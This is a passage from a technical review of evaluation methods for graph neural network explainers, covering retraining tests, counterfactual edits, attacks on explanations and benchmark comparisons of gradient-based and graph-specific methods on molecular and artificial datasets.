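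| | Random | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Noise preserved the predictions much better, but it did so about equally well for random edges, so this result is little help in judging whether an explanation is right. This may be partly because the reference explanations are large. They contain about 61% of the edges in the first task and 46% in the second, so a random selection of the same size shares many edges with them. Reducing distribution shift removes one source of error, but a test must also distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

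### Retraining on the altered graphs

GInX-Eval deals with the shift by letting the network learn from altered graphs. Amara and colleagues adapted the idea from a test for image networks. They run an explainer on every graph, delete the top 10% of edges from both the training and the test graphs, and continue training the network on the result. They repeat this with larger shares of the edges. The GInX score for a share t is

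GInX(t) = 1 − accuracy on the altered test graphs,

so a high score means that the deleted edges carried information the network could not replace.

They checked the procedure on artificial graphs that contain either houses or grids. Neither of these motifs contains the other, unlike the house and cycle in BA-2Motifs. Without retraining, accuracy fell even when they deleted the irrelevant edges first. With retraining, accuracy stayed level when they deleted the irrelevant edges first, but dropped sharply once they deleted the 10% of edges that the reference explanation ranked highest.

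The results for real explainers were less encouraging. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion and PGExplainer did no better than random deletion. GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and the self-explaining network GSAT were competitive with random deletion and with the reference explanations. The gradient methods and occlusion scored lowest on every dataset except Benzene, although they had beaten GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer in the ordinary fidelity test on the same data.

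Random deletion is a hard baseline to beat because it often damages the informative part of the graph. A BA-2Motifs graph with a house has about 26 edges, six of them in the house. Deleting 30% of the edges at random removes at least one house edge about nine times in ten. Amara and colleagues also note that informative edges are often correlated, so losing a few can be as damaging as losing them all. In other cases, the remaining edges make up for the loss. After they randomly altered half of the edges in their version of MUTAG, a retrained network still classified about 85% of the molecules correctly, compared with about 91% originally.

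The method of removing edges again made a difference. Deleting edges reduced accuracy by on the order of 0.1, but setting their weights to zero reduced it by only about 0.01. In the type of GIN used here, a message adds a transformed edge weight to the sender's values, so an edge with zero weight still passes on those values.

Retraining can show whether the remaining graph contains enough information to predict the label, but not whether the original network used the deleted edges, because the retrained network is a different one. Suppose two motifs always occur together and the original network relies only on the first. An explainer that correctly highlights the first motif gets a low GInX score, since the retrained network can still predict the label from the second. The deletions may also reveal the label. If an explainer deletes rings from one class and chains from the other, a retrained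 network could learn to recognise the gaps. GInX-Eval is therefore better suited to checking whether a dataset's reference explanations contain useful information than to deciding which explainer describes a given network most accurately. Amara and colleagues also recommend it for validation instead of routine use, though their reason is the computation that retraining requires.

### The smallest edit that changes the prediction

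A counterfactual explanation is the smallest edit to a graph that changes the prediction. Some methods only delete edges, but others can also add them, so they can show that a prediction depends on a missing connection, which a subgraph can't show. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) describe a network that predicts whether two drugs are safe together. Adding an interaction between one of them and a third drug might reverse the prediction, which would be worth investigating if a patient already takes the third drug.

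The table compares several such methods with a plain search that tries combinations of up to two deletions and two additions. It shows how often each method changed the prediction and how many edits it needed on average when it succeeded. BBBP is the blood-brain barrier dataset.

| Method | Approach | BA-2Motifs | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | Tries small edits until one works | 100%, 1 edit | 65%, 1.6 edits |
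| CF² | Learns a mask; deletes edges only | 79%, 5.1 edits | 22%, 2.1 edits |
| GCFExplainer | Seeks edited graphs that serve many inputs | 100%, 4.3 edits | 100%, 16.8 edits |
| D4Explainer | Generates graphs with a diffusion model | 88%, 36.7 edits | 90%, 10.5 edits |
| RSGG-CE | Trains a generator against a discriminator | 96%, 8.5 edits | 34%, 4.7 edits |
| GIST | Adapts style transfer from image work | 57%, 29.6 edits | 38%, 28.0 edits |

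One edit was always enough on BA-2Motifs, as we might expect because a house and a cycle differ by a single edge. D4Explainer averaged more edits than these graphs have edges. The plain search is practical only for small graphs and often ran out of time on the real datasets.

Villia and colleagues also measured how much of each edit was necessary by checking which of its subsets left the prediction unchanged. For D4Explainer on BA-2Motifs, only 40% did, so most partial versions of its edits were enough to change the prediction. No method did best on every measure, and the ranking also depended on the task. When a network labelled individual nodes, CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes edges, changed every prediction on BA-Shapes with about one deletion each. On another artificial dataset, Tree-Cycles, it succeeded for only 39% of the nodes, while D4Explainer succeeded for all of them.

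Another of their measures is the share of edits that touch the planted motif, which they treat as a sign of quality. For the plain search on BA-2Motifs, this share was only 60%. Yet each of those single edits changed the network's prediction, including the 40% that fell outside the motif. The edits outside the motif may show that the network responds to something else, such as the total number of edges, or the network may be making errors on unfamiliar graphs. A successful edit doesn't show which is the case. Neither does an adversarial attack, which also looks for a small edit that changes the prediction.

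### Small edits that change the explanation

An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the prediction. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) added or deleted two edges in each graph. They kept every edge of the original explanation, kept the pattern of neighbour counts similar, and used only edits that left the network still predicting the correct label. Across three explainers and six datasets, their stronger attack changed on average between 20% and 70% of the edges in the explanation. The table gives the results for MUTAG.

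| Explainer | Explanation changed by two random edits | Explanation changed by two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 35% | 65% |
| PGExplainer | 45% | 65% |
| GSAT | 26% | 70% |
| Squared gradient | 18% | 54% |

The squared gradient, a method from image work, was also vulnerable to the attack's edits, which were chosen to mislead other explainers. Random edits also changed a substantial part of the explanations. Some of this change may be variation between runs, since Di Mauro and colleagues found that GNNExplainer often produces different explanations for the same graph when restarted.

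An explanation that changes when the graph changes may still be correct, because the network may reach the same label from different evidence. Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, came closer to measuring errors by using artificial graphs with known reference explanations. They scored each explanation by its overlap with the reference, meaning the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. In a graph of about 300 nodes, an average of 5.6 deliberately chosen edits reduced PGExplainer's overlap from 0.64 to 0.38 and changed only 0.2% of the predicted labels. Fifteen random edits barely affected the overlap, but this comparison is weak because random edits spread over the whole graph mostly miss the small neighbourhood that determines a node's label. Randomly rewiring edges within that neighbourhood reduced the overlap to 0.05, but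 also changed about 20% of the labels.

The chosen edits also shifted the network's predicted probabilities by 0.14 on average. Although the attack targeted PGExplainer, other explainers lost accuracy by similar amounts on the same dataset. Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer both fell from 0.71 to 0.40, and GNN-LRP fell from 0.71 to 0.39. Methods that work so differently are unlikely to fail by almost the same amount independently. The edits may have changed which edges the network relied on, in which case the explanations should have changed too.

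## Graph-specific and image-derived methods compared

Explainers designed for graphs sometimes outperform image-derived methods when researchers test both on the same networks, but simple gradient methods have matched or beaten them in several large comparisons. Which kind does better depends heavily on what the test measures. These mixed results suggest that the structure of graphs does not in itself make image methods unsuitable.

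### Deleting edges in order

In the largest of these comparisons, which appeared in July 2026, Nerini and colleagues generated about two million explanations with eight explainers. They tested two-layer GCNs and GATs on ten tasks, one about nodes and one about edges for each of five datasets.

Their main measure, pertinence, compares an explainer's ranking of edges with random rankings. They delete edges from the target's computation graph in the explainer's order until the prediction changes, up to 100 edges. They then delete edges in a random order and calculate the share of steps at which the explainer's order gives a lower output. Suppose the output falls to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in the explainer's order and to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 in a random order. The explainer's order gives a lower output at the first and third steps and the same output at the second, so the score is 2/3. They average this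 score over many random orders.

| Method | Node classification | Node regression | Edge classification | Edge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Plain saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
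| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

All these scores are for rankings of edges. The eighth explainer, deconvolution, is a close relative of guided backpropagation and had the same scores.

The gap between Input×Gradient and plain saliency probably comes from the gradient's sign. Every edge in an unweighted graph has a weight of 1, so Input×Gradient is just the signed edge gradient. Common saliency software takes the absolute value, so an edge that strongly opposes the prediction ranks near the top. Deleting that edge raises the output, which counts against saliency.

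GNNExplainer and GraphMask both train their masks with gradients that pass through the network. This casts doubt on the explanation given by Nerini and colleagues, who attribute the success of gradient methods to their direct access to the network's weights and describe GNNExplainer and GraphMask as relying on random perturbations. GNNExplainer's low score more likely reflects the loss of information about gradient size that He and colleagues described, since pertinence depends entirely on the order of the edges. GraphMask took 3 to 12 seconds per explanation, which suggests that Nerini and colleagues optimised it separately for each target. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had found that version far weaker than the one trained across many graphs.

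Pertinence also counts the steps an explainer wins and ignores the margin. In node classification, changing the prediction took an average of 37 deletions in integrated gradients' order, 43 in GNNExplainer's and 61 in GraphMask's. The first two averages are close, given that each has a standard deviation of more than 20. The gap in pertinence also nearly disappears for node features, where GNNExplainer scored 0.90 in node classification, against 0.94 for Input×Gradient and 0.61 for plain saliency.

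The choice of explainers limits the result further. Nerini and colleagues included only methods that handle both node and edge tasks, score both features and edges, and have an open-source licence. This excluded SubgraphX, PGExplainer and GNN-LRP, and left only two methods designed for graphs. They acknowledge this selection bias. None of the tasks involved labelling whole graphs. A tie counts as a failure, so a score below 0.5 doesn't always mean the ranking is worse than random. Their code is proprietary, which makes the study hard to repeat.

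Within those limits, the evidence favours Input×Gradient over GNNExplainer for ranking edges in node and edge tasks. Input×Gradient is also much faster, taking 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per explanation compared with 0.9 to 2.7 seconds for GNNExplainer.

### Finding a known pattern

The ranking differs in *NICE*, which compares explainers on GINs that classify whole molecules. It scores each explainer by how well its top 30% of edges match a known substructure. Its version of MUTAG is different again, with 1,768 molecules. The alkane task is to detect molecules with both an unbranched carbon chain and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen).

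| Dataset | Measure (%) | Random | Saliency | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | F1 | 20 | 49 | 32 | 52 | 54 |
| | Recall | 40 | 90 | 59 | 92 | 94 |
| | AUC | 55 | 85 | 67 | 86 | 87 |
| Benzene | F1 | 31 | 47 | 26 | 65 | 78 |
| | Recall | 33 | 51 | 51 | 67 | 83 |
| | AUC | 52 | 64 | 62 | 76 | 87 |
| Alkane | F1 | 9 | 0 | 32 | 26 | 27 |
| | Recall | 34 | 0 | 60 | 95 | 98 |
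| | AUC | 52 | 34 | 67 | 84 | 86 |

GNNExplainer's F1 scores on benzene and alkane don't fit its recall, which is the share of the reference edges it found. Its F1 is lower than random on benzene and higher than every other method's on alkane. If every explainer keeps the same number of edges, F1 and recall should rise and fall together, because both depend on how many of those edges are correct. On benzene, however, saliency and GNNExplainer each found 51% of the reference edges, but their F1 scores are 47 and 26. On alkane, GNNExplainer found far fewer reference edges than NICE and still has the higher F1. Either GNNExplainer kept a different number of edges on these datasets or the table contains an error. AUC is the safer measure here because it doesn't need a cutoff. By AUC, GNNExplainer is slightly behind saliency on benzene and well behind PGExplainer on all three datasets.

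Saliency failed on alkane by every measure, and no reference edge ranked in its top 30%. The network classified every test molecule correctly, so it may have relied on something other than the reference edges, or its response to those edges may have levelled off. The test set is small, with 113 molecules.

Saliency had a higher F1 than GNNExplainer on six of the eight datasets in the comparison, and PGExplainer had a higher F1 than saliency on six. In the overall F1 ranking, the two image methods, guided backpropagation and saliency, came fifth and sixth of ten, behind NICE and three other graph-specific explainers but ahead of GNNExplainer and two newer graph-specific methods.

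NICE's first place deserves some caution because its designers ran the comparison. They didn't test SubgraphX, nor did they test Input×Gradient or integrated gradients, the strongest simple methods in the deletion tests. NICE is also partly an image-derived method, because it computes its final scores with an adaptation of integrated gradients. Its results are good evidence that a trained explainer can recover known substructures better than plain saliency, but they don't show which family of methods is better.

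### The same molecules, two rankings

The two comparisons above differ in their tasks, networks and explainers as well as in what they measure. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) came closer to isolating the effect of the measure in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. They introduced GraphXAI, a library for testing explainers, and scored each explanation for both agreement with a known pattern and faithfulness to the network.

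Agreement is the overlap with the reference (atoms in both, divided by atoms in either), and the best match counts if a molecule has several valid references. For faithfulness, they keep the original values of only the most important 25% of atoms and compare the new class probabilities with the old:

unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Identical predictions give 0. If probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.20.

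The next table gives the results for a network that detects benzene rings.

| Method | Agreement with the ring (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.371 | 0.513 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.291 | 0.551 |
| PGExplainer | 0.169 | 0.375 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.129 | 0.444 |
| Plain gradient | 0.122 | 0.262 |
| Random | 0.108 | 0.513 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.044 | 0.182 |

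The best explainer in this table depends on the measure. SubgraphX, a graph-specific method, found the ring best, but its explanations preserved the prediction no better than random atoms did. Integrated gradients, an image method, preserved the prediction best but overlapped with the ring less than random atoms did.

The cutoff may contribute to the reversal. These molecules average 20.6 atoms, so the top 25% is about five atoms, while a benzene ring has six. An explainer that correctly picks ring atoms therefore gives the network an incomplete ring, which may not be enough to preserve the prediction. The faithfulness test also suits integrated gradients because it removes feature values, and integrated gradients estimate the contributions of those values.

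Rankings for agreement also changed between datasets. On a task that requires both fluorine and a carbonyl group, the plain gradient matched the reference best, at 0.132, while SubgraphX scored 0.008, far below the 0.087 for random atoms. SubgraphX returns a connected subgraph, which puts it at a disadvantage when the reference is two separate groups. This can't fully explain its low score, because Grad-CAM has no such restriction and scored 0.005. On MUTAG, no method exceeded 0.085.

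SubgraphX did score best on both measures in one setting. Agarwal and colleagues generated an artificial graph of 13,150 nodes in which each node's label depends on how many planted houses its neighbourhood touches. When the explanations were sets of nodes, SubgraphX had an agreement of 0.324 and an unfaithfulness of 0.254. The runners-up were both image methods, Grad-CAM for agreement (0.222) and the plain gradient for unfaithfulness (0.392). When the explanations were sets of edges, the two measures again favoured different methods. SubgraphX had the best agreement (0.271), but its unfaithfulness of 0.548 was worse than the 0.419 for random edges. PGExplainer had the lowest unfaithfulness (0.171) but agreed with the reference less than random edges did.

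### Random edges and easy targets

An explainer can outperform others and still be of little use if random selection does as well. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, compared nine methods, including two random ones, on nine real datasets. They measured unfaithfulness, which is how much the prediction changed when only the top 25% of edges or features were kept, averaged over the target node and slightly altered copies of it. Random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness on most datasets.

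The table shows scores for two of the datasets, and lower scores are better. In the credit graph, the nodes are people with similar spending and payment patterns. The other is a citation network of scientific papers.

| Method | Credit graph | Citation network |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.020 | 0.431 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.021 | 0.430 |
| PGExplainer | 0.028 | 0.338 |
| GraphMask | 0.012 | 0.586 |
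| Random node features | 0.098 | 0.529 |
| Plain gradient | 0.092 | 0.528 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.147 | 0.528 |
| GraphLIME | 0.038 | 0.260 |

The edge methods easily beat the gradient methods on the credit graph, mostly because the test removes edges when evaluating edge methods and node features when evaluating gradient methods in this study. Even when chosen at random, edges did much better than features. GNNExplainer did no better than a random baseline of the same kind on either dataset, and the plain gradient showed no useful improvement over its own baseline. GraphMask was the best method on the credit graph and the worst on the citation network.

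Random edges probably do well on the credit graph because it is dense. Its nodes average about 96 neighbours, and the graph was constructed so that neighbours resemble one another. A random quarter of them, about 24 people, will have nearly the same average features as the full set, so a network that averages messages will make nearly the same prediction. Low unfaithfulness on such a graph is therefore weak evidence that an explainer has found anything meaningful.

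Artificial datasets can be too easy in a different way. Chaszczewicz describes how Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer warned in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that a trivial rule can sometimes find the planted motif. In BA-Shapes, a node in a house sits next to the rest of the house, so listing its nearest neighbours recovers much of the reference explanation. Personalised PageRank is another such rule. It scores nodes by how often a random walk starting from the target visits them, without using the graph neural network.

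The 2022 benchmark GraphFramEx confirmed the problem. According to Chaszczewicz, simple baselines such as PageRank almost always beat more sophisticated explainers on the early artificial datasets. A high score on those datasets shows that an explainer selects parts of the graph near the target, which is weak evidence that it has identified what the network relies on. GraphFramEx also tested explainers on ten real datasets without reference explanations, measuring how the network's output changed when only the explanation was kept or when it was removed. Plain gradient saliency did best overall. This supports the deletion results of Nerini and colleagues, although plain saliency was among the weaker gradient methods in their study.

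### Networks that take another route

Faber and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that a network can predict the right label without using the reference explanation. In BA-2Motifs, for example, a network could separate houses from cycles by predicting "cycle" by default and "house" only when it detects evidence of a house. No part of a graph with a cycle would then cause the prediction. The usual scoring still requires an explainer to highlight the cycle, and penalises one that correctly highlights nothing.

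Redundant evidence has a similar effect. The BA-Shapes network, for example, often needed only the triangle or the square of a house motif. An explainer may also miss the motif if the network learned the task badly and did not learn to use the motif.

Faber and colleagues designed three artificial datasets to avoid these problems. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer performed poorly on them. The gradient methods gave mixed results, and none did well on all three. These results weaken the case against image methods, because the datasets removed some of the flaws that could have hidden an advantage for graph-specific explainers, and no advantage appeared. But the test covered only two such explainers.

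The default-class problem has led to a different kind of benchmark in chemistry. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) presents 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks with explicit rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron, an indole (a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring containing nitrogen) or more than four rings. When the substructure is absent, as it is in 98% of the molecules in the boron task, the correct explanation is empty.

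AUC is undefined for molecules with no correct edges to find, so Proszewska and colleagues use a different test for them. An explainer passes if it produces no outliers, meaning scores that lie more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) outside that middle half. An explainer that gives every atom the same score passes, whether that score is 0 or 0.3, but one that singles out two atoms in a molecule without boron fails. The two tests can favour different methods. Proszewska and colleagues expected gradient methods to rank substructures well when they are present but to produce false peaks when they are absent, because some sensitivity remains wherever information can reach the output.

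NICE's comparison includes four of these tasks, scored only by agreement with the substructure.

| F1 (%) | Random | Saliency | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an indole | 29 | 50 | 42 | 47 | 69 |
| Matches a listed warning pattern | 29 | 50 | 39 | 46 | 59 |
| Has more than four rings | 41 | 38 | 52 | 53 | 59 |
| Has a ring of more than six atoms | 35 | 47 | 46 | 53 | 58 |

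The warning patterns are substructures known to cause false positives in drug screening. Saliency beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer at locating particular substructures but did worse than random when the network had to count rings. Counting tasks may be poorly suited to this kind of scoring, because many different selections of rings can justify the label.

Proszewska and colleagues argue that once a network has recovered the rule behind the labels, an explanation that matches the rule should also be faithful to the network. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network has recovered the rule. As *WOMBAT* (2026) points out, a poor score on B-XAIC could still come from a network that learned a spurious correlation. *WOMBAT* therefore replaces trained networks with 14 message-passing networks built by hand to detect specified chemical patterns, so that researchers know the logic behind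 each prediction. Earlier "true-to-the-model" benchmarks used classifiers with hard-coded rules for the same reason.

When researchers build a network by hand, they can rule it out as the source of a wrong explanation. But they still have to decide whether a correct explanation includes all redundant causes or just one. Hand-set weights may also behave differently from trained ones, so an explainer that succeeds on a hand-built network could still fail on networks in actual use.

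### Differences between tasks and networks

The type of task explains some of the disagreement. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) found that gradient methods worked better when networks labelled nodes, while methods that alter the graph worked better when networks labelled whole graphs. This fits the newer results, where gradient methods did best on Nerini and colleagues' node and edge tasks and trained explainers did best on NICE's molecular tasks. It also fits the finding by He and colleagues that edge gradients rarely change sign in node tasks but almost always do in graph tasks, which makes the gradient at full weight less reliable in graph tasks.

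In the whole-graph tasks, explainers that score edges clearly outperformed those that score nodes. Longa and colleagues suggest this is because the edge methods, unlike the node methods, were designed for graphs. But the comparison can't separate the effect of a method's origin from the effect of scoring edges rather than nodes. This matters because Nerini and colleagues found that image methods do very well when applied to edges.

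Even within the whole-graph tasks, the best-performing type of method depended on the measure. Explanations from methods that alter the graph matched the planted motifs most closely, while methods that train a generator to produce explanations had the best fidelity.

The network's design also affects how well explanation methods perform. On the artificial graph from GraphXAI, SubgraphX scored best for both a GIN and a GCN, but Grad-CAM's performance depended on the network. Its unfaithfulness was 0.452 for the GIN, clearly better than the 0.579 for random nodes, but 0.620 for the GCN, barely better than the random score of 0.638. Some designs also learn a task better than others. In B-XAIC's indole task, a GIN achieved an F1 score of 98%, averaged over the two classes, while a GCN reached 84% and a GAT 67%. Scoring explanations of that GAT against the indole structure would largely test whether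 the GAT had learned to recognise indoles.

*GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven explainers, all of which work by altering the graph. Seven look for the evidence behind a prediction, and four look for edits that change it. The study found that these methods are unstable under noise, which is a real weakness, but it included no gradient methods, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two families.

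General advice drawn from such results has not held up well. GraphFramEx included a decision tree that recommends an explainer based on the measure and the type of explanation a user wants, but Chaszczewicz notes that the best explainer on a new dataset was one the tree never recommends. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as a default but advise users to measure pertinence again on their own data, using 50 to 100 predictions for a first assessment and at least 200 before relying on an explainer in production.
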